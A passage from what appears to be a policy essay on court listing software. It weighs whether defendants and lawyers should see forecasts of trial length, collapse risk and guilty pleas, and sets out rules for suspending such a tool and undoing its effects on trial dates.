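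### Should the parties see the forecast?

A party can already ask a judge to change a Crown Court trial date, but the judge needs a good reason to do so. A party who doesn't know that a forecast influenced the date can't point out that the forecast was wrong. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and other users to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Those people can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly harm them. The Act gives people neither right when a scheduling tool falls outside the high-risk category.

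Courts should normally disclose forecasts of trial length before they set the date. Lawyers have to estimate the length and keep their estimate up to date, so they are well placed to spot a mistake and tell the court, for example if the forecast doesn't account for the need for an interpreter. Both sides should see the forecast at the same time, because otherwise a firm that appears in the same court every week may work out how the tool behaves, while a defendant without a lawyer can't.

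Disclosure makes gaming easier. A lawyer who knows that an extra witness adds two days might name one to get a firmer slot. But lawyers already know about the five-day threshold in the new tiers, so secrecy wouldn't remove the incentive. Where possible, the court can rely on facts it can check, and it can compare each firm's estimates over time with how long its trials actually last. That comparison needs care, since lawyers might prolong a trial to match an estimate.

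Disclosing a forecast that a trial will not go ahead is riskier, because a witness who hears that the chance is only 30 per cent may decide not to come. The court could instead tell the parties what obstacle the tool has found, such as a report that the prosecution hasn't handed over. They could then deal with it, and the trial might go ahead after all. If the court lists the trial for the same slot as another, the practice direction already requires it to tell the parties so clearly.

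Forecasts of guilty pleas are the hardest to defend. The Judiciary of England and Wales rejected a proposal for judges to indicate likely sentences to defendants who hadn't asked, partly because it risked putting undue pressure on them to plead guilty. A defendant who learned that the court's software had predicted a guilty plea might feel similar pressure. Keeping the forecast secret would avoid that pressure, but the court would then be acting on a prediction the defendant couldn't contest.

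Courts would do better not to use software to forecast individual pleas. They could still forecast what share of a month's trials will end in guilty pleas, which helps them plan without labelling anyone. Lawyers could tell the court about particular cases, as they do now. The court might lose some accuracy and leave a few more courtrooms empty, but that seems worth accepting to keep a prediction of guilt out of the decision about when to hold the trial.

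### When to switch the forecast off

A stopping rule works best if the owner sets it before anyone has seen the results. For a listing tool, the owner could agree to suspend it if ready trials lost their slots significantly more often than in the hold-out group, or if the longest waits grew by more than a set number of weeks. Permission to use the tool should also expire on a fixed date unless the owner renews it. In magistrates' courts, the practice direction already requires local listing schemes to be proportionate, evidence-based and transparent, and to operate only for as long as necessary. It doesn't set the same conditions for local arrangements in the Crown Court.

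The thresholds have to allow for chance. Suppose the owner tests a harmless tool on a new batch of cases every quarter for three years, using a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm in the 12 tests is 46 per cent. A stricter threshold of about 0.4 per cent for each test would keep that chance below 5 per cent, but the owner would need more cases to detect real harm.

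*When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. If a tool sets trial dates 14 months ahead, a review after six months is too early to show whether those trials failed. Reviewers can still check whether some types of case are getting later dates than similar cases in the hold-out group, and the owner could pause the tool on that evidence alone.

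Switching off the tool wouldn't change the dates it had already influenced. Trials could still take place on those dates more than a year later, and models trained on the results could prolong the effect. The owner would need a list of every pending case in which staff had acted on the forecast, so that judges could decide which to bring forward. Moving them all at once would displace other people's trials, so the judges would have to weigh the effect of delay on both groups, as the listing rules already require.
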